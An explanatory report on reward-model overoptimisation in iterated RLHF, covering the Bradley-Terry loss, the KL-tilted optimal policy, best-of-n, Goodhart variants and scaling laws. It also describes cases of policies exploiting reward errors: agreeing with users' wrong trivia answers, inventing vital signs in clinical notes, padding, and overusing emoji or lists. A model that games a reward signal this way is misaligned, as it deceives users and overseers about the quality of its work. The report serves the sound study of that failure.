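# Why reward models fail to generalise to new output distributions during iterated RLHF

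## What are reward models and iterated RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of their responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score highly. The method lets developers train for qualities, such as tact or humour, that nobody can write down as a formula. Its weakness is that training changes the responses, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike the text it learned from.

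Meta ran into this with a chatbot that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model, with reward models that the team kept retraining on fresh comparisons. Before each release, the team checked how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's for the same prompt. Successful versions won between 50 and 65 percent of the time. Version 12 won 70.7 percent on prompts from real users, but in a week-long test on randomly chosen users, engagement depth (how much people used the chatbot, among those who used it at all) fell by 2.9 percent. Version 12 also started to fill its replies with emoji.

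There is only weak evidence that the reward model favoured emoji. When Nie and colleagues stripped emoji from the text before scoring it, the average number per reply still rose during training, from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The case does show that the reward model gave an unusually high score to a chatbot that users liked no better than the previous version, and by one measure liked less.

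### From comparisons to scores

RLHF usually starts from a model already trained in two stages. Pre-training on a large body of text teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good responses written by people. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and assembled about 13,000 prompts for this stage, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, which is a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response.

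Good demonstrations are expensive, and for many qualities there is no single correct answer to demonstrate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that people often find comparing two responses much easier than writing an ideal one. Absolute ratings, such as marks out of ten, do not work well either. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried absolute ratings early in their work for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* and found that people could not make fine distinctions consistently. So the usual unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one.

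The reward model is typically a pre-trained language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To connect that number to the labels, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

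If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2, and the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that a person would choose A. Equal scores give 0.5. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference, and therefore the probability, unchanged, so no number of comparisons could show whether the "true" scores were 3 and 1 or 103 and 101.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the labels look probable. For each pair the loss, known as cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the label:

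> loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

If response A scores 3 and response B scores 1, the loss is 0.13 when the labeller chose A and 2.13 when the labeller chose B. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. Liu and colleagues note that if the network's internal description of each response stays fixed and only the last layer learns, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' lists of features. For a model the size of LLaMA 7B, each list has 4,096 entries.

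Because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. This caused problems when Nie and colleagues tried to find the prompts their chatbot handled worst by picking those with the lowest average scores. Long conversations scored systematically lower whatever their quality, and the selection over-represented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four.

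### Training the policy against the score

Once there is a reward model, the policy can train without people in the loop. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left at that, the policy may wander far from sensible text, so most systems subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model:

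> maximise: average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's. Each response that the policy now writes has one probability under the current policy and another under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, measured in nats. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat. With β at 0.1, a response that has become 20 times more likely loses about 0.3 points of reward.

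Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied, and in their style-writing tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers had not been asked to judge. It also stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used a weak penalty, with β set to 0.001, so that a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.1. It also said the penalty might be wholly unnecessary.

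Most RLHF uses one of two algorithms to train the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of responses that score better than expected, and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes in one step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but samples several responses to each prompt and rates each one against the group. Both push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so the choice between them matters little here.

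### One round of iterated RLHF

In its simplest form RLHF collects comparisons once. Iterated RLHF repeats the whole cycle, so that people also compare the outputs of the newer policies. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the cycle out as an algorithm. One round goes like this:

1. Take a set of prompts and have the latest policy write two responses to each. In round one that policy is the supervised fine-tuned model; afterwards it is whatever the previous round produced. Labellers pick the better response in each pair.
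2. Combine the new pairs with those from earlier rounds, or throw the old ones away. If the old pairs stay, the data are a mixture of text from every policy so far.
3. Fit a new reward model to the resulting pairs. No new text enters at this step.
4. Train the policy against the new reward model. The prompts need no labels, and the responses come from the policy itself, which changes with every update.
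5. Return to step 1 with the policy that comes out.

The problem starts at step 4, where the reward model scores outputs from a policy that training has changed since it produced the labelled pairs. Iteration shortens this lag but doesn't remove it, because the comparisons are always between outputs of an earlier policy.

Developers run the cycle at very different speeds. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a single policy training run because they expected the trained policy's samples to differ greatly from the original model's. Bai and colleagues worked on a roughly weekly schedule and mixed new comparisons with old. They also showed their crowdworkers samples from several snapshots of the policy at once, since RLHF tends to make a policy's output less varied and a single snapshot would have produced monotonous data. Ouyang and colleagues said that the steps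 could be "iterated continuously", but most of their own comparisons came from supervised policies, so InstructGPT's reward model was trained mainly on text that predated any reinforcement learning.

One round's output can also reach the next through supervised fine-tuning data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal favoured outputs containing the creature words over outputs to the same problem without them. The habit spread to responses outside that personality, and OpenAI later found many examples in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a later model. If the reference policy has already learned a habit from an earlier round, the KL penalty, which keeps the new policy close to the reference, does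 nothing to discourage it.

### A large reward model in place of the labellers

Checking whether a policy has really improved means judging its outputs at many points during training, and collecting that many human judgements costs too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the human judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT work whose scores it treats as the truth. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

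The experimenters then train the policy on the proxy reward alone, but record both the proxy and gold scores. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, the policy is overoptimising. Detecting this in ordinary RLHF would take a fresh round of human labelling. Wolf and colleagues applied this design to iterated RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label responses to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds.

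The design's main limit, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that it captures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Ziegler and colleagues found an example of the second gap. Their summariser mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and their labellers liked it very much, probably because some of them used copying as a quick check for accuracy. A gold model cannot make this kind of error, because whatever it scores higher is better by definition.

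The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct, but the gold model is itself a reward model fitted to a finite set of human comparisons. Its scores may be unreliable when a policy in training writes text very different from the text in those comparisons. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, so the gold model could share a proxy's mistakes and conceal them. Both problems would tend to make the measured damage too small, so a fall in the gold score is better evidence of trouble than a steady gold score is of safety.

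### Distribution shift and calibration

Distribution shift means that the inputs a model meets in use differ from those it was trained on. An input that is rare or absent in the training data is out-of-distribution. A reward model's input consists of a prompt and a response, and either can shift. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, test the two kinds of shift separately. In prompt shift, the prompts change. For example, they train a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and test it on summaries of news articles. In response shift, the prompts come from the same source but a different model answers them. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, create shifts by translating only the prompts, only the responses, or both.

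Policy training on a fixed set of prompts produces only response shift, which is the kind that most research on iterated RLHF concerns. A deployed chatbot also faces prompt shift, because users change what they ask and because the prompt in a long conversation includes the chatbot's own earlier replies. A new pattern in its responses therefore appears in its prompts one turn later.

A reward model might still score unfamiliar text well, because distribution shift is a change in the inputs and does not imply error. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "misgeneralisation" for cases where a reward model gives inaccurate rewards to inputs absent from its training data.

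Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A reward model outputs scores rather than confidences, but the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, so people should prefer the higher-scoring response in about 88 of 100 such pairs. LeVine and colleagues measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into ten bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

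A reward model whose confidence is always 0.6 and which is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated but of little use. Calibration still matters as much as accuracy for policy training, because the algorithm uses the size of the scores and not just their ranking. Bai and colleagues reason that if the scores are calibrated, a given gain in reward should translate into a predictable rate of human preference, provided the responses stay within the range of scores on which they checked the calibration. Policy training is meant to raise scores, so it can push responses outside that range.

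## How does training lead the policy to outputs the reward model overrates?

Training moves the policy away from the reference policy by making high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, whether or not the scores are right. If the reward model overrates some rare kind of response, training makes that kind more common, by an amount that the KL-penalised objective determines.

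### The policy that maximises the objective

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the policy's probability of writing response y, π_ref(y) the reference policy's probability, and r(y) the score. The objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the policy that maximises it:

> π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

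Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and put that in place of the score in the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

> objective = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

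Statisticians call π* an exponential tilt of the reference policy. The factor by which a response's probability changes depends only on its score. Two responses with the same score keep the same relative odds as under the reference policy, and if one scores a point higher, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e^(1/β). Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because Z absorbs it. Korbak and colleagues point out that if β were zero, the best policy would produce only the top-scoring response, even with a perfect reward model.

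Suppose 0.1 percent of the reference policy's responses have a flawed style. The reward model scores them 3, but their true value is −1. All other responses have a score and a true value of 0. The formula then gives the following results.

| β | Share of flawed style | Mean proxy score | Mean true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | 0.1% | 0.003 | −0.001 | 0 |
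| 1 | 2% | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.86 | −0.29 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 64% | 1.93 | −0.64 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 2.87 | −0.96 | 6.4 |

With β at 1, the flawed style's odds grow by a factor of e^3, or about 20, and it remains rare. With β at 0.3, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, so the style makes up most responses despite starting odds of 999 to 1 against it. Another style that also makes up 0.1 percent of reference responses, but has the ordinary score of 0, becomes 23 times rarer with β at 0.3.

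Real training only approaches this optimum, and it cannot reward a response that the policy never produces. But a style that appears in 0.1 percent of responses will turn up about 100 times in 100,000 samples. Each time, the reward model scores it far above average, and the update makes it more common in later batches.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) calculated the tilt for a real language model answering trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer. They allowed only two responses, the correct answer and the user's. Before tilting, the model chose the user's answer 3.1 percent of the time. Tilting it towards the scores of a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, with β = 0.25 in this report's notation, raised this rate to 37.7 percent.

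In a second experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a model to write clinical notes from transcripts of medical consultations. A language model judged the notes using a rubric that rewarded documented vital signs. The researchers first had the rubric revised using eight labelled notes from the untrained model, but that model invented vital signs so rarely that the revision did not fix the problem. After 128 updates, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs had risen from 1.6 to 19.8 percent, and quality, as rated by a stronger model, had fallen from 0.651 to 0.563.

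### Why true reward can rise before it falls

In the example with the flawed style, the true value falls from the start because there are no good responses for the policy to favour. If 10 percent of the reference responses are good, with a score and true value of 1, the mean true value starts at about 0.10. As β decreases, it rises to a peak of about 0.25 near β = 0.65, because the good responses are common and gain share first. The flawed style then takes over, and the mean true value falls to −0.75 at β = 0.3. The mean proxy score rises throughout.

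As the penalty weakens, 1/β rises and the policy optimises harder. The mean true value changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value over the current policy's responses. Higher-scoring responses from the reference policy were usually better, but most of the high-scoring responses from the policy with β at 0.3 are flawed.

The curve can take other shapes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that this leaves four possibilities: steady improvement, immediate decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Any of these can occur with an imperfect reward model, depending on where its errors lie in relation to the responses that training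 favours.

### Best-of-n sampling

A simpler way to optimise against a reward model leaves the policy's parameters alone. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Larger n means stronger selection, and the usual formula for the resulting divergence is

> KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking the reference policy's responses by score. Let u be the fraction of them that score below a given response. If that response is drawn, best-of-n selects it only when the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could produce it, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the formula. The divergence is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times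 as likely, whereas the tilt has no such fixed limit.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. It is close to exact when the n draws are very unlikely to include the same response twice, which is normal for long text. If there are only two possible responses, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

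In the original two-score example, best-of-n gives the same result as the tilt. About 3,100 draws give a 96 percent chance that at least one has the flawed style, in which case best-of-n selects a flawed output. The true divergence is again 6.4 nats, while the formula gives 7.0.

### Selecting on noise

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several mechanisms behind it. The mildest is regressional Goodhart. Suppose the score S is the true value V plus independent noise X. A response with a very high score is then probably better than average, but it has probably also had lucky noise, so its true value tends to be lower than its score. Gao and colleagues prove a formula for the size of the shortfall in their study of overoptimisation, the one that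 used a large gold reward model in place of human labellers:

> E[V | S = s] = E[V] + (s − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the true value and the noise both have mean zero, with variances of 1 and 3 respectively, then a response that scores 4 has an expected true value of 1, and the other three-quarters of its apparent gain is expected to be noise.

The remaining quarter is real, though, so under the formula's assumptions stronger optimisation always raises true reward somewhat. Tilting and best-of-n both choose responses by score alone, so they don't change the average true value at each score. The policy's mean true value is therefore a linear function of its mean score, with a positive slope equal to the ratio of variances.

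The formula assumes that true values are normally distributed and that the noise is independent of them. The noise must also be normal or, for an approximate version, confined to a very narrow range. *Whether or Where?* (2026), an analysis of best-of-n, makes it possible to relax the assumption that true values are normal. If the noise is normal, the expected true value never decreases as the score rises, whatever distribution the true values have.

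The assumption that the noise is normal is harder to drop. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), consider noise that follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's, so extreme noise is much more common than extreme quality. Score and true value are then negatively correlated among the top-scoring responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), show that with such noise, if a policy accepts only responses above a threshold score and the threshold keeps rising, the mean true value eventually falls back to the reference policy's average.

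But independent noise cannot push true reward below that starting average, whatever the noise's distribution. A better response is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, because it can pass with less favourable noise. The same is true of best-of-n and the tilt, which also favour higher scores. The clinical notes ended up worse than the untrained model's, which suggests that the judge's errors depended on what the notes contained.

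Kwa and colleagues also looked for thick tails in real reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, were roughly normal on 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. On random strings of tokens, the evidence was ambiguous. They then searched for text that would score as high as possible. The best they found was so improbable that using it for 1 percent of responses would raise the KL divergence from the original policy by 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. These results make thick-tailed noise an unlikely explanation for falling reward in this model, though they describe the distribution of scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

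### Leaving the region where the score works

Extremal Goodhart, in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, occurs when selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the learned relationship was only an approximation, good enough for the observed data but wrong beyond them. In other cases it was right for the observed data, but a different relationship applies elsewhere, as in their example of an instrument that reads too low in winds above its design limit.

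Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Training then produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, and at some point extra length stops helping. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, they had seen policies give very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

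The flawed style in the worked example is a case of this kind. Among 1,000 pairs of reference responses, only about two responses would have it, so the reward model could agree with almost all the labels and still be wrong about the style. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The variance formula accounts for noise, which makes scores unreliable even on familiar text, but not for errors that depend on the kind of text the policy has moved to.

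### The curves measured by Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. In most experiments, they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against the proxy reward, using either best-of-n or PPO. They mostly left out a KL penalty because they found that it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They then plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy.

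The square root is a natural choice. If the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an exponential tilt that costs K nats raises the mean score by σ√(2K). A perfect reward model would then give a straight line when plotted against d. The gold reward instead followed two curves, with different fitted values of a and b for each:

> best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)
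>
> reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a sets the early gains, and b sets how quickly they turn into losses. On the best-of-n curve, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the peak KL divergence. On the reinforcement learning curve, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the peak KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

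Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is good evidence that, at least in their setup, the formula describes a real pattern and doesn't just fit the data used to choose it.

The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts, and results for individual prompts were much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top response was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top response described a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

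For reinforcement learning, the fitted coefficient *a* was the same for reward models of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. A larger reward model therefore let the policy go further before the gold reward peaked, and the peak was higher.

More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. With more, they all improved, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law relating a and b to the number of comparisons. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons did not raise the gold reward, while a single pass through 8,000 raised it substantially.

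The size of the policy made little difference, although a more capable policy might have been expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

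KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did to reach the same reward. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the true score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. When the true score was plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

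Gao and colleagues attribute the early shortfall mainly to regressional Goodhart and the later decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. The variance formula partly supports this, because no decline can occur under its assumptions. But Gao and colleagues did not test whether the text was novel or the noise had heavy tails, so the curves alone do not prove that unfamiliar outputs caused the decline.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in training with rubric rewards, where a grader checks each response against a list of criteria. On medical questions of a different kind from those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

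### How much preference data is worth

Gao and colleagues had left open how the best achievable reward depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

> √(min{log M, K})

The derivation uses a simplified model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Two limits then apply. A policy that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), as with the tilt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so a policy that uses the comparisons can do little better than pick the best of those. The expected maximum of n normal variables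 grows with √(log n), which gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The smaller limit applies. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further from the reference policy cannot increase true reward, because the comparisons contain no more information to select on. Extra data raise the ceiling on true reward very slowly. With p at 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 37 percent.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of responses from one fixed policy. They then applied best-of-n with each proxy to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the proxy's highest average gold reward at any n.

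With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve in √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. This clearly rules out rapid growth with data. The square root itself is less certain, because a curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, a difference too small to be statistically significant. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) did fit better than log M when the labels were noiseless. When random errors changed a third of the labels, the fit fell to around 95 or 96 percent, and log M did very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

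Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the experiment increased M only by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000. The law may partly reflect the value of seeing more kinds of prompt, and it could look different if developers collected more comparisons on the same prompts.

The new law accounts for the height of the peak in the 2022 curves but explains less about the fall after it. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder can stop helping but cannot lower true reward on average. Real reward models do not estimate true reward this well. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies. They used best-of-n and a tilt calculated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses per prompt, so every response they scored was sampled from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning can produce text that the reference policy would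 almost never produce in 8,192 attempts.

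## Why does a good fit to the training pairs leave new outputs badly scored?

When the policy writes text unlike anything in the labelled pairs, the reward model scores it by extending whatever pattern fitted those pairs, and the score can be very wrong. Suppose, for example, that the quality of a reply depends only on its length. Quality rises by 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words, then falls at the same rate as the reply starts to ramble. The labelled replies are all between 50 and 250 words long.

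Within the range of lengths in the training pairs, true quality rises linearly with length, so a reward model that gives 1 point per 100 words fits the labels as well as any model could. It correctly predicts that when two replies differ by 100 words, people will prefer the longer one 73 percent of the time. When the policy later writes an 800-word reply, the reward model scores it 8, but its true quality is −2. A 250-word reply has a score and a true quality of 2.5. The reward model gives the 800-word reply a 0.996 probability of being preferred to the 250-word one, but the true probability is 0.011.

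The fitted line might keep rising for any of three reasons. The training pairs may not show how quality changes after 300 words. The reward model may have learned to score replies by word count when something else made them good. Or it may be unable to represent a score that rises and then falls with length. More pairs of the same kind would not help in any of these cases, and each would need a different fix.

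### Underdetermination

Suppose the reward model learns two numbers: the points per 100 words for the first 300 words, and the points per 100 words after that. Training on the pairs sets the first number to 1. No training reply is longer than 300 words, so every value of the second number gives the same loss.

| Points per 100 words beyond 300 | Score of the 800-word reply | Predicted probability that it beats the 250-word reply |
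|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.996 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.62 |
| −1 (the true value) | −2 | 0.011 |

The training pairs underdetermine the reward model because many scoring functions fit them equally well but score other outputs differently. According to Liu and colleagues, when only the last layer of a reward model learns, comparisons identify only the combinations of weights that change the score differences within the training pairs. Real text can differ from those pairs in many ways besides length.

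A few comparisons between long replies would correct the error. Ten comparisons, each between two replies that are longer than 300 words and differ in length by 100 words, would typically favour the true slope over the rising one by odds of about 100 to 1.

Without such comparisons, something other than the labels determines the second number, which may be the random starting weights, the order of the training examples or the language model underlying the reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much these factors matter. They pre-trained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which controls the starting weights and the sample of pre-training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

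The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same source. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Eisenstein and colleagues then had one reward model choose the best of n summaries and scored its choice with the others. A single random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 averaged 2.88 when scored by the model that chose it, 2.63 when scored by models with the same pre-training seed, and 2.35 when scored by models with a different seed. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when a model with a different pre-training seed did the scoring.

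Two models with different pre-training seeds also disagreed more often about the best summary as the number of candidates grew. They picked the same summary 78 percent of the time from 2 candidates, 40 percent from 16 and 26 percent from 64. Some of this decline would occur even on familiar text, because a larger set contains more near-ties and more summaries that a model overrates by chance.

Reinforcement learning gives more direct evidence. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak, and it was much lower between reward models with different pre-training seeds. No reward model had picked these five summaries from a larger set, so the near-ties and lucky errors that best-of-n selection produces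 cannot explain the drop in agreement. But RLHF also tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, and similar summaries are harder to rank consistently, so unfamiliar text may be only part of the reason for the drop.

The choice of base model also matters in current reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) score every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

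When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again. They traced it to the probabilities that the two base models assign to such words before any reward-model training. Preference data probably contain few one-word answers, so the scores of these answers depend largely on pre-training rather than on the labels. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect on ordinary responses. In an experiment with 977 prompts, reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did.

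Reward models trained with different seeds can also share the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy against each of five reward models, and against the average of all five. With three of the five, and with the average, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50 percent. Only about 8 percent of replies in the preference data were lists. They were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour lists, yet most of the reward models did. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) proposed combining several reward models into an ensemble, but an ensemble can expose an error only where its members disagree.

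### Shortcuts

The example so far assumes that length itself makes replies better, at least up to 300 words. More realistically, useful points make a reply better, and longer replies contain more of them. If every training reply makes exactly one useful point per 100 words, a reward model that scores replies by word count fits the pairs as well as one that scores them by useful points. Word count is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts preference in the data but doesn't make replies better.

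A policy can exploit this shortcut without writing unusually long replies. Suppose it pads a one-point reply to 250 words. A reward model that counts words scores the reply 2.5, but its true quality is at most 1. The reward model predicts a 62 percent chance that people prefer this reply to an unpadded 200-word reply that makes two points, while the true chance is at most 27 percent. The training pairs include 250-word replies and one-point replies, but no 250-word replies that make only one point.

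The shortcut does not have to match quality perfectly. In an experiment described in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), researchers put the same sycophantic phrase at the start of 80 percent of the chosen responses and 20 percent of the rejected ones, then trained reward models on the result. If only one response in a pair has the phrase, that response is 16 times as likely to be chosen as rejected. The scores that fit such data best therefore give the phrase a bonus of log 16, or about 2.8 points, whatever the rest of the response contains. In the running example, that is worth as much as 280 words of useful content. As the reward model fits the labels better, the bonus it gives the phrase gets closer to 2.8 points.

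Real preference data contain unintended shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an automated search for them in the RewardBench 2 test set. In the Focus part, nine of the ten strongest predictors of the label were features such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In the Safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label correctly every time they appeared (a precision of 1.00). In the part that tests precise instruction-following, the search found no significant shortcut among 95 candidates. Developers use RewardBench 2 to compare reward models, so part of a model's score can come from the same shortcuts that a policy will later exploit.

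Length is the best-known shortcut, but recent reward models often favour shorter answers rather than longer ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the others fewer than 190. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer was padded.

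The oldest of the five models did no better than chance on the ordinary answers, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also reports a marked penalty on longer answers in mathematics.

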